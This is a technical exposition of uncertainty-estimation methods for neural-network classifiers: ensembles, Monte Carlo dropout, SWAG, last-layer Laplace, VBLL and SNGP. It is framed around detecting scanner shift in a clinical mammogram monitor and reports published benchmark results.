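Rewarding disagreement between networks during training improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. Some of these ensembles did worse than a single network. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three medium-sized networks fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement, and to 70.2% with a strong one. Slightly penalising disagreement gave 71.4%. Across 149 large-network ensembles, 74% did as well or better when training discouraged disagreement.

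Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that are already correct and confident, which make up most of a large network's output. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. Neither can go above 1, so they can disagree substantially only if one becomes less confident. If it falls to 0.60, the members' average loss rises by 0.250, and the diversity term offsets only 0.031 of that. When both members give 0.5, one can rise to 0.7 while the other falls to 0.3, and the average prediction stays the same. Small networks make more of these uncertain predictions. The explanation also fits regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and large regression ensembles did benefit from training for diversity.

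These results concern how well an ensemble predicts, and a monitor that predicts slightly worse could still give better warnings. However, the researchers also found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which diversity training had produced the most disagreement. The additional disagreement was therefore not concentrated on likely errors, and it would mostly add noise to an alarm.

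Mixing different architectures creates disagreement without making the members worse. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 mixed ensembles and found them slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members were equally good. Using more accurate networks improved results far more, even though the most accurate networks made nearly identical predictions.

In the earlier studies that Abe and colleagues reviewed, training ensemble members to disagree gave clear gains only with small networks or additional training data. With additional data, engineers could reward disagreement only on unfamiliar images, without disturbing correct predictions on familiar ones. But they would need examples that resemble the shifts they expect, and a clinic may not have those before its new scanner arrives.

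## Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic weight averaging

Training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, an extension of stochastic weight averaging, get all their ensemble members from a single training run. Monte Carlo dropout creates them by switching off random parts of the trained network. SWAG draws new sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the weights the network had at different points late in training.

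### Leaving dropout on

Engineers first used dropout to stop networks from learning quirks of the training examples. At each training step, dropout sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so no unit can depend on particular others being active. The dropout rate is the share of units set to zero. After training, engineers normally turn dropout off, so the same scan always gets the same prediction, and scale the weights to make up for the extra active units.

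Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. The network makes T predictions for each input, each with a fresh random selection of units, and averages them:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, ωₜ)

Here ωₜ is the set of weights that remains after the t-th selection. Each pass counts as one member.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on a handwritten 1 that they rotated in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5, and the last five as a 7. Over 100 passes on the middle images, the scores for different digits overlapped, and the probability of a single digit could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which a single prediction with dropout off would not have shown.

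### Why it counts as Bayesian

Variational inference replaces the intractable posterior over a network's weights with the closest match from a family of simpler distributions, using KL divergence to measure closeness. Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that imitates dropout, in which each weight matrix is a fixed matrix Mᵢ with randomly chosen columns set to zero. Fitting the distribution q means finding the matrices Mᵢ that minimise

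−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and p(ω) is the prior. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The first term is a sum over the training examples. One random selection of units per example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and for a classifier this estimate is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with dropout on.
2. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which is weight decay.
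3. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore already minimises this objective, up to a constant factor. Anyone who has trained a network in this way has fitted q without knowing it.

q approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that defines a probability distribution over functions. The network's activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output, determines which Gaussian process this is, so the choice of activation function affects the warning. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values far outside the range of the data. The spread of the predictions kept growing with distance from the data when the networks used ReLU, which has no upper limit, but stayed bounded when they used tanh, which levels off.

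### The dropout rate and the number of passes

More passes make the average more precise. If a class probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a standard error of 0.063 after 10 passes and 0.006 after 1,000. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. But extra passes can't reveal uncertainty that the random selections of units don't produce.

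The dropout rate has a more fundamental effect. Take a single linear layer with inputs xⱼ and weights wⱼ. If dropout at rate r scales up the surviving inputs to keep the average output the same, the variance of the output is

r/(1 − r) × Σⱼ (wⱼxⱼ)²

For the same weights, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation. The formula has no term for the number of similar inputs the network saw in training, so the data can affect the spread only through the weights.

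Ian Osband criticised dropout on these grounds in a 2016 workshop paper subtitled "Bayes, bootstrap and the dangers of dropout". Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) later turned the objection into a proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Copying every example in the dataset 1,000 times doesn't change the average loss that training minimises, so the trained weights and the spread stay the same. A Bayesian posterior would become about 32 times narrower (the square root of 1,000) if the copies counted as new evidence. Osband and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that a fixed dropout rate doesn't respond to the data.

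One reply is that the proof holds the weight penalty fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows, so more data should change the weights even though the dropout rate stays the same. Gal and Ghahramani also observed that training can compensate for the rate. On the carbon dioxide data, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads but ended with almost indistinguishable ones. This evidence covers only one small dataset and two similar rates, and Gillis and Trappenberg still list sensitivity to the rate among the method's weaknesses, because the same number controls both how strongly dropout restrains the network and how much its predictions vary.

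Concrete Dropout (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) extends Monte Carlo dropout by optimising the dropout rates together with the weights. The data-fit term in the variational objective grows with every new example, while the KL term does not. A learned rate can therefore fall as evidence accumulates, unlike a fixed rate.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) justifies dropout differently, on the grounds that each random selection of units acts like a network trained on a different sample of the data. This would supply the variation that deep ensembles lack because their members share one training set. According to the paper, however, dropping units after training doesn't fully reproduce the effect of training on different data.

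The absolute size of the spread in dropout's predictions matters little for an alarm. If every prediction varies twice as much as it should, engineers can correct for this by setting the alarm's threshold on ordinary scans. A spread that fails to narrow on familiar scans is a bigger problem, because unfamiliar scans then stand out less.

### Networks trained without dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's variational argument covers only networks trained with dropout. An engineer can add dropout to any trained network, but if the weights were not trained with units missing, removing units damages the network. Its predictions will then vary on familiar scans as well as unfamiliar ones, and the argument no longer justifies treating that variation as uncertainty about the weights.

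Retraining with dropout doesn't always work. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) placed dropout before every weight layer of three image classifiers and tried rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. A rate of 0.05 worked best for two of them. The third, a 164-layer network (PreResNet-164), didn't perform reasonably at any of these rates. A clinic that buys a trained classifier may not have the training data to retrain it, and the classifier's architecture may not work well with dropout.

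### Stochastic weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) doesn't need dropout. It continues the training of an ordinary network:

1. Train the network as usual until it performs well.
2. Keep training, but hold the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) constant and fairly high, so that the weights wander among good solutions instead of settling on one.
3. Record the weights θᵢ at regular intervals, commonly after each epoch, or full pass through the training data.
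4. Average the T recorded sets: θ_SWA = (1/T) Σᵢ θᵢ.
5. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it by their typical mean and variance, recompute those statistics for the averaged weights.

According to the 2018 paper that introduced SWA, ordinary training tends to stop at the edge of a region of good solutions, and the averaged weights lie nearer the centre. In Maddox and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, SWA raised PreResNet-164's accuracy from 78.5% to 80.2%.

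SWA produces one set of weights and therefore one prediction per input, so the disagreement rate, variance and mutual information are always zero. SWA can improve a deployed classifier, but on its own it can't provide a warning based on disagreement.

### SWAG samples around the average

Maddox and colleagues' addition, SWA-Gaussian or SWAG, treats the recorded weights as a rough picture of the posterior. It fits a Gaussian distribution with mean θ_SWA to them and draws members from it. The covariance has two parts. The diagonal part holds the variance of each weight on its own:

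Σ_diag = diag((1/T) Σᵢ θᵢ² − θ_SWA²)

where the squares apply to each weight separately. The low-rank part describes how weights move together. At each recording, SWAG subtracts the running average so far from the current weights, and it keeps the last K of these differences as the columns of a matrix D:

Σ_low-rank = DDᵀ/(K − 1)

The full distribution is a Gaussian with mean θ_SWA and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank). The ½ is there because both terms include the variance of each weight.

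An example with two weights shows why the low-rank part helps. Suppose training takes the weights through (0.8, 1.2), (1.0, 1.0) and (1.2, 0.8), and the network's output depends only on their sum, which stays at 2. Sampling from the diagonal part alone moves the weights independently, so the sum varies with a standard deviation of 0.23. The low-rank part moves them only in opposite directions, which does not change the sum. Full SWAG combines the two parts, reducing the standard deviation to 0.16.

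To draw a member, SWAG takes a list z₁ of random numbers, one for each weight, and a list z₂ of K more, all from a standard normal distribution:

θ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

SWAG stores K + 2 vectors, each as long as the vector of weights: the mean, the average of the squared weights, and the K columns of D. Maddox and colleagues used K = 20, so the storage is 22 times that of the network. For 10 million weights at four bytes each, this is 880 megabytes, which doesn't have to fit on the graphics processor. A full covariance matrix would have 100 trillion entries.

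Each new member also needs its own batch-normalisation statistics, computed by running training data through it. In Maddox and colleagues' tests, skipping this step made the predictions clearly worse. They used 30 members in most experiments, although about three were enough to match SWA's log probability on one CIFAR-100 network. A production system would probably draw its members once and store them.

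SWAG has a problem similar to that of choosing a dropout rate, because the learning rate determines how far the weights move and so how much the members differ. An earlier theory gives the learning rate at which the recorded weights best match the posterior. When Maddox and colleagues applied it to real networks, it gave a rate of about 4, whereas a practical rate is about 0.1. The theory assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution, but they found directions in which it curved downwards. Their Gaussian matched the shape of the loss well in the directions that training had explored most, but they expected it to underestimate the variance in most other directions.

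### Early results on shifted photographs

Maddox and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, a set of photographs from a different source with nine of the same ten classes. The tenth is monkeys, which the classifiers had no label for, so the test mixes shifted inputs with some OOD ones. These are the results for a network called WideResNet, where "loss" is the average of −ln p for the correct class:

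| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, STL-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, STL-10 | Loss, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 76.8% | 0.017 | 0.156 | 1.131 |
| SWA | 96.5% | 77.5% | 0.009 | 0.141 | 1.005 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 96.5% | 77.5% | 0.008 | 0.137 | 0.971 |
| SWA with Monte Carlo dropout | 96.4% | 76.9% | 0.009 | 0.142 | 0.991 |
| SWAG | 96.3% | 77.1% | 0.009 | 0.102 | 0.871 |

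SWAG gave the best probabilities on the new photographs, from STL-10, while adding dropout to SWA barely changed its calibration. But SWAG's expected calibration error (ECE) was more than ten times its value on familiar photographs. If all of that error was overconfidence, SWAG's average confidence on STL-10 was about 87%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network, when both were right about 77% of the time. An engineer monitoring SWAG's average confidence would then have seen it fall roughly half as much as accuracy did.

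The evidence on unknown classes was weaker. Maddox and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and measured how much its predictive entropy differed between those classes and the other five. The score is a KL divergence taken in both directions, so higher is better. SWAG scored 3.31, an ordinary network 3.14, Monte Carlo dropout 3.04 and SWA 1.68. Maddox and colleagues name SWAG and dropout as the best on this measure, although the ordinary network scored higher than dropout.

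On familiar CIFAR-100 photographs, one SWAG run had a loss of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for a three-network ensemble and 0.648 for a five-network ensemble. SWAG saves training time, but it needs 30 predictions per photograph instead of three or five. In a monitor that runs on every scan, the extra predictions may eventually use more computation than the shorter training saved.

### A test from 2026

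Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, tested both methods again on CIFAR-10, with distorted photographs and several sets of OOD inputs. Monte Carlo dropout used a rate of 0.2 and 10 passes, and SWAG drew 10 members from a distribution fitted over 20 additional epochs. They compared these methods with their own classifier, VOLTA, which makes one prediction by comparing an image's features with a learned prototype for each class. VOLTA had an ECE of 0.010, while the ten established methods ranged from 0.044 to 0.102. Its AUROC for OOD inputs was 0.802.

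The comparison gave VOLTA an advantage, however. It used features from a network pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, whereas the dropout and SWAG networks were small and trained on only 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. VOLTA also had its probabilities corrected by temperature scaling. A clinic could reasonably conclude that a good pretrained backbone with temperature scaling may help more than sampling from a weak network. To find out whether sampling adds anything, Ray and Srivastava would have had to apply it to the same backbone.

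### Why the samples can share a mistake

Gal and Ghahramani describe dropout's distribution as having many peaks, since every selection of units gives a different network, but Gillis and Trappenberg say that both dropout and SWAG explore a single solution. The descriptions are compatible because the many networks dropout can produce are all parts of the same trained network. At a dropout rate of 0.05, about 90% of the units are active in both of any two passes, with the same weights. SWAG changes all the weights, but only around their average from one training run.

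Suppose a mammogram classifier has learned to treat fine grain in the old scanner's images as a sign of healthy tissue, and many of its units respond to this grain. Dropout that removes 5% of the units leaves most of these in place. SWAG's members also rely on the grain if the network already did when SWAG began recording weights. When a new scanner produces similar grain around a tumour, all the members from either method can confidently classify the image as healthy, and their mutual information will be close to zero. Separately trained networks differed more than such samples in Fort and colleagues' tests, so one of them might have learned to rely on something else, but this isn't guaranteed.

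Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, explain that a second set of weights adds almost nothing to the Bayesian average if it makes nearly the same predictions as the first, even when both fit the data well. They illustrated this on a small regression problem, using a slow but nearly exact sampling method as the reference. As they added networks to a deep ensemble, its predictions quickly approached the reference. A factorised Gaussian variational method, which explores only one solution, was far too confident in the gaps between the data, and drawing more samples barely helped. This method is neither dropout nor SWAG, but they also explore only one solution.

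### MultiSWAG

Wilson and Izmailov's remedy, MultiSWAG, trains several networks from separate random starting weights, fits a SWAG distribution around each, and draws members from all of them. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) gives the combined distribution for K networks as an equally weighted mixture:

q(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ N(θₖ, Σₖ)

Here θₖ and Σₖ are the SWAG mean and covariance of network k. Training takes as long as for a deep ensemble of the same size, but prediction takes much more computation. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 members from each distribution, so five networks would make 100 predictions per image. They also proposed MultiSWA, which uses only the mean of each distribution and so takes no more computation than a deep ensemble. Its members' predictions still differ because the members come from separate training runs.

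Wilson and Izmailov tested these methods under shift by distorting CIFAR-10 photographs in 16 ways, at five levels of severity. MultiSWAG had a clearly lower loss than a deep ensemble on heavily blurred photographs, even with many networks, while on mildly blurred ones it helped most when there were few networks. MultiSWA also did better than the deep ensemble, and the other distortions gave similar results. Gillis and Trappenberg say only that MultiSWAG closes much of the gap between SWAG and deep ensembles, which understates what Wilson and Izmailov reported. The loss depends only on the averaged prediction, so a lower loss on blurred photographs doesn't show that the members disagreed more there.

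Jordahn and colleagues found that the same combination did slight harm on familiar photographs, but this need not conflict with these results. If the extra spread mainly lowers confidence, it would help on badly blurred photographs, where networks tend to be overconfident, and hurt where an ensemble is already underconfident.

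## Bayesian treatment of the last layer only

Dropout and SWAG need a separate pass through the whole network for each ensemble member. Last-layer methods avoid most of this computation by keeping a single set of weights in the backbone (every layer except the last) and putting a probability distribution only on the weights of the last layer.

The backbone turns a scan x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x). For each class k, the last layer multiplies the features by weights wₖ to get a raw score, or logit, wₖᵀφ(x). The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each member is one draw of the last-layer weights. All members receive the same features, so a monitor computes φ(x) once and repeats only the last layer's multiplication. With 512 features and 10 classes, the last layer takes 5,120 multiplications per member, while a pass through an image backbone commonly takes hundreds of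 millions.

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) timed how long different methods took to classify CIFAR-10 test photographs. An ordinary network took 1.2 seconds, and averaging 100 samples of its last layer took 1.7 seconds. Two methods that sample the weights of every layer took 100 and 151 seconds with only 20 samples.

If the weights have a Gaussian distribution, so do the logits, and a monitor can draw logits directly instead of weights. This gives the same scores for a single scan. But if the monitor draws new logits for every scan, "member 3" is a different classifier each time, so an engineer who wants each member's disagreement rate over a batch should draw the weights once and reuse them for every scan.

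### The last-layer Laplace approximation

This method can start from a network that somebody has already trained. With two classes, one list of weights is enough, and the steps are:

1. Take the trained last-layer weights μ, which lie at a peak of the posterior, as the centre of the distribution.
2. Measure the curvature at the peak, which is how steeply the loss rises as the last-layer weights move away from μ. The curvature matrix is H = I/σ₀² + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)φₙφₙᵀ, where σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight, and φₙ and pₙ are the features and predicted probability of training example n.
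3. Invert the matrix to get the covariance of the weights, Σ = H⁻¹. Where the loss rises steeply, the weights have little room to vary.
4. For a new scan, compute the mean of the logit, μᵀφ, and its variance, v = φᵀΣφ.
5. Average the predicted probability over this distribution. A good approximation is p ≈ s(μᵀφ / √(1 + πv/8)), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the two-class softmax. With more classes, the usual approach is to draw samples and average them.

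Suppose a classifier has two features and trained weights of (2, 1). The first feature was common in the training scans and the second was rare, so the curvature is 25 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Inverting the curvatures gives weight variances of 0.04 and 1. The variance of the logit is then 0.04φ₁² + φ₂².

| Features | Mean logit | Logit variance | Probability, ordinary network | Probability, Laplace | Sampled last layers choosing the other class |
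|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0.16 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0% |
| (0.5, 3) | 4 | 9.01 | 0.982 | 0.867 | 9% |

The ordinary network assigns the same confidence to its predictions for both scans. The Laplace approximation assigns lower confidence to the second prediction because it depends on a weight that the training data barely constrained.

The approximation in step 5 divides the logit by a positive number, which can't change its sign. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that this leaves every two-class decision unchanged, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy. The prior variance σ₀² still needs tuning. Raising it lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but also on familiar ones.

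With many classes, the covariance matrix becomes impractically large. A last layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about 2 million weights, so its full covariance matrix has about 4 trillion entries. Kronecker factors, one matrix for the features and one for the classes, reduce this to about 5 million. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) still cite the amount of computation needed for curvature as a limit on using Laplace approximations with large pretrained models.

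### What Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Earlier work by Hein and colleagues had shown that if someone multiplies almost any input to such a network by a larger and larger number δ, the network's confidence approaches 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer prevents this. As δ grows, confidence approaches a limit no higher than

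s(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction that the data constrain best.

The proof assumes two classes, a fixed ReLU backbone and the approximation in step 5. "Far from the training data" refers only to inputs moved away by scaling. A new scanner's images have pixel values in the ordinary range, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

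The limit can also be very close to 1. In the two-feature example, the formula allows a confidence above 0.9999999, but the confidence reached depends on the direction in which the input is scaled. If the backbone has no bias terms, scaling up the strange scan indefinitely raises its confidence only from 0.867 to 0.893, while scaling up the familiar scan raises its confidence above 0.999999.

Kristiadi and colleagues then tested networks with more than two classes. They ranked inputs by confidence and computed the AUROC for OOD inputs, including random noise multiplied by 2,000:

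| Training data | OOD inputs | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| Handwritten digits | Scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 0.892 | 0.920 |

The improvement on real images was small. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly to make confidence low on unscaled noise, which makes the success on noise less impressive. Even so, the digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.9% on the scaled noise, so the two-class guarantee doesn't hold for every network with more than two classes. A Laplace approximation over all layers reached 0.973 in the same test.

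### Variational Bayesian last layers

The Laplace approximation measures the spread of the weights after training. VBLL, the method introduced in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024), learns this spread during training instead. It gives each class a Gaussian distribution over its weights, with mean w̄ₖ and covariance Sₖ.

Like Monte Carlo dropout, VBLL fits its distribution q by variational inference, with a prior p. For a training example with features φ and correct class y, the expected log probability of the label is

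w̄ᵧᵀφ − E[ln Σₖ exp(wₖᵀφ)]

The second term has no simple formula, but the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and a Gaussian logit with mean m and variance v has an average exponential of exp(m + v/2). Substituting this gives an objective that training can maximise without drawing any samples:

(1/N) Σₙ [w̄ᵧₙᵀφₙ − ln Σₖ exp(w̄ₖᵀφₙ + ½φₙᵀSₖφₙ)] − (1/N) KL(q ‖ p)

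This version leaves out an optional term for noise in the logits. When all the covariances Sₖ are zero, the first part is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If every logit for a training scan has a variance of 9, the objective for that scan drops by 4.5, so training reduces the variance where there are many training scans. The KL term keeps the variance close to the prior's elsewhere. Because of the substitution, training maximises only a lower bound on the usual variational objective.

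Engineers can train the backbone and last layer together, with weight decay on the backbone, or fit the last layer to a frozen backbone. Harrison and colleagues tried the frozen option on film reviews, using features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. VBLL gave clearly better probabilities than an ordinary classifier when there were few labelled reviews. The frozen option would therefore suit a clinic that buys a large backbone and has few labelled scans of its own.

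For photographs, they reported these AUROCs, where "near" means that the CIFAR-10 classifier saw CIFAR-100 photographs or the reverse:

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| VBLL, trained jointly | 0.969 | 0.900 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| VBLL, frozen backbone | 0.943 | 0.895 | 0.843 | 0.804 |
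| Last-layer Laplace | 0.965 | 0.898 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |

The last-layer methods mostly beat the ensemble on house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs. The ensemble was best on the near tests, which are harder and closer to the changes a monitor in a clinic would need to detect. VBLL's score here was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so we can learn little from these results about whether its samples disagree.

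Some of the differences may also come from the training runs. A Laplace approximation should hardly affect accuracy, yet on CIFAR-10 the ordinary network's accuracy was 95.8% and the Laplace version's was 96.3%, which suggests that the two results came from different trained networks. On CIFAR-100 both had 80.4% accuracy, and the AUROC for house numbers still rose from 0.799 to 0.834, but ECE nearly doubled, from 0.107 to 0.210.

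A second version of VBLL models each class's features as a Gaussian and flags scans that don't fit any class. It did worse than the ordinary network in all four tests. Adding a distribution over the backbone's weights to the first version lowered its AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images from 0.969 to 0.832.

### SNGP adds a constraint on the backbone

In the two-feature example, a scan with features (4, 0) lies well beyond the familiar scan at (2, 0). The last-layer Laplace approximation nevertheless gives a more confident prediction for it, with a probability of 0.999, because it lies in a familiar direction. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that uncertainty should depend on distance from the training data instead. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian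 process (SNGP), changes both the last layer and the backbone.

The new last layer approximates a Gaussian process, in which two scans influence each other's predictions according to the distance between their features, h and h′. This influence is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Far from all the training scans, an exact process has a logit whose mean returns to zero and whose variance rises to its maximum of 1, so the predicted probabilities become nearly equal.

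An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP converts the features into D random waves:

Φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(Wh(x) + b)

W and b are random and stay fixed. Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024. An ordinary linear layer on top of Φ behaves approximately like the Gaussian process. The layer's covariance comes from the same Laplace steps as before, with Φ in place of φ and a prior variance of 1. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a simpler version that gives the logits of all classes the same variance.

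*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, presents this layer as a practical way to make uncertainty grow with distance, not as a closer approximation of the exact process.

The constraint on the backbone should keep different inputs apart. It relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(h) to their input h. If moving the input by some distance changes the correction by at most α times that distance, with α below 1, then each block multiplies the distance between two scans by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. To enforce the limit on α, SNGP estimates after each training step how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector (its spectral norm), and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a bound c.

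The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance between two scans could shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58 times. Other parts of the network, such as batch normalisation, also rescale the signals, so Liu and colleagues treat c as a setting to tune. The proof needs a bound below 1, but Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used 6.0 in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods.

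### When the backbone discards the difference

Suppose the two-feature mammogram classifier receives the misfiled chest X-ray, and the backbone gives it the features (2, 0), the same as the familiar scan's. The X-ray's logit variance is then 0.16, its probability is 0.980, and almost every sampled last layer predicts the same class. A better distribution over the last layer wouldn't help, because if φ(x) = φ(x′), then wᵀφ(x) = wᵀφ(x′) for every w, and the predictions for the two images are identical.

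Researchers call this feature collapse. It can happen because ordinary training optimizes a backbone only to separate the known classes. The backbone can discard details that don't help with that task before the last layer, including those that would identify an image as a chest X-ray. Members of a deep ensemble have separate backbones, so one may keep a detail that the others lose.

Liu and colleagues illustrated the problem with two classes of points on a plane, shaped like ovals or crescents. They gave a 12-layer network a Gaussian-process last layer but left the backbone unconstrained. The network's uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the boundary between the classes, so points unlike the training data could get low uncertainty if they were far from that boundary. They attribute this to the backbone being free to discard information. When they constrained the backbone,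 the uncertainty looked much more like that of an exact Gaussian process.

They also tested each change separately on photographs. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are high when a method finds most OOD inputs with few false alarms. Unlike AUROC, these scores depend on how common OOD inputs are.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, near |
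|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Constraint only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

On CIFAR-100, neither the Gaussian-process layer nor the constraint on the backbone helped by itself, but the two together did, as one would expect if the unconstrained backbone had discarded the relevant differences. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian-process layer provided most of the benefit without the constraint. The results on chatbot requests fell between these two patterns, with an AUROC of 0.897 for the ordinary network, 0.941 with only the Gaussian-process layer added, and 0.969 for SNGP, which uses both changes.

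Kristiadi and colleagues had also tried Gaussian-process last layers without a constraint. When trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, this method had an AUROC of 0.631, below the ordinary network's 0.788. All this evidence for feature collapse is indirect, because the comparisons measure how well each method detects strange inputs, not whether the network gave those inputs familiar features.

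SNGP also improved calibration on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. Its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.153 for the ordinary network and 0.087 for the ensemble. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 3.91 for the ordinary network and 38.10 for the ensemble.

SNGP's lead over ensembles is less certain. Liu and colleagues scored OOD inputs with a measure they had found to work better for distance-aware models such as SNGP. In a later comparison by Harrison and colleagues, SNGP did worse than the ensemble on both near-OOD tests.

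Keeping inputs apart is useful only if the distances between them reflect differences that matter. Two mammograms of the same breast from different scanners can differ in every pixel, while a small tumour changes only a few. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) acknowledges that distances between raw inputs may not be meaningful, but argues that the constraint that keeps inputs apart leaves the backbone enough freedom to learn better distances. That freedom also lets the backbone shrink differences that matter. The paper adds that SNGP leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights, which Bayesian networks and ensembles include.

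### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Deep ensembles remain hard to beat on larger photographs. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on textures and on pictures of plants and animals from another collection. Ensembles detected these OOD inputs clearly better than a single ordinary network. The single network was, however, highly competitive at declining to classify the familiar photographs it was most likely to get wrong.

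In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that only separately parameterised full networks provide the strongest uncertainty estimates, but they also give top ratings for OOD detection to some single-network methods that measure how far an input's features lie from the training data. These methods have no ensemble members whose predictions could disagree. A clinic that only wants to catch misfiled images may therefore gain more from a backbone whose features separate unusual images from the training data than from sampling the last layer.

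Chun and colleagues also leave the pretrained network unchanged. They train a small additional network that adjusts the logits for each input and turns them into a distribution over class probabilities. They report better uncertainty estimates than earlier add-on methods, with almost no extra computation. But the additional network reads the features from the last hidden layer, so it can't recover a difference that the pretrained network has already removed.

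Members that share a backbone can disagree too little for a disagreement-based alarm, even without complete feature collapse. Nguyen and colleagues built their monitor, D3M, on VBLL and found that the sampled predictions mostly agreed with the average one. To increase disagreement, they rescaled the logits and drew each member's class at random from its probabilities instead of taking the most likely class. The resulting disagreement reflects the random class draws as well as uncertainty about the weights. Even without rescaling, a member that gives the same probabilities as the deployed model, (0.7, 0.3), would disagree with that model's most likely class on 30% of draws.

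## Whether uncertainty and disagreement rise under shift

Disagreement does rise as photographs become less like the training data, at least on CIFAR-10. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared four classifiers built on the same 18-layer network: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout with four passes, a deep ensemble of four, and BatchEnsemble, a cheaper design whose four members share most of their weights. They tested each on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, on copies with corruptions such as blur and noise at the strongest of five levels, and on house numbers, which are OOD. The results are averages over five training runs:

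| Method | Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Ordinary | 0.941 | 0.034 | 0.073 | – |
| Single network | Corrupted | 0.558 | 0.323 | 0.327 | – |
| Single network | House numbers | – | – | 0.480 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary | 0.936 | 0.021 | 0.120 | 0.022 |
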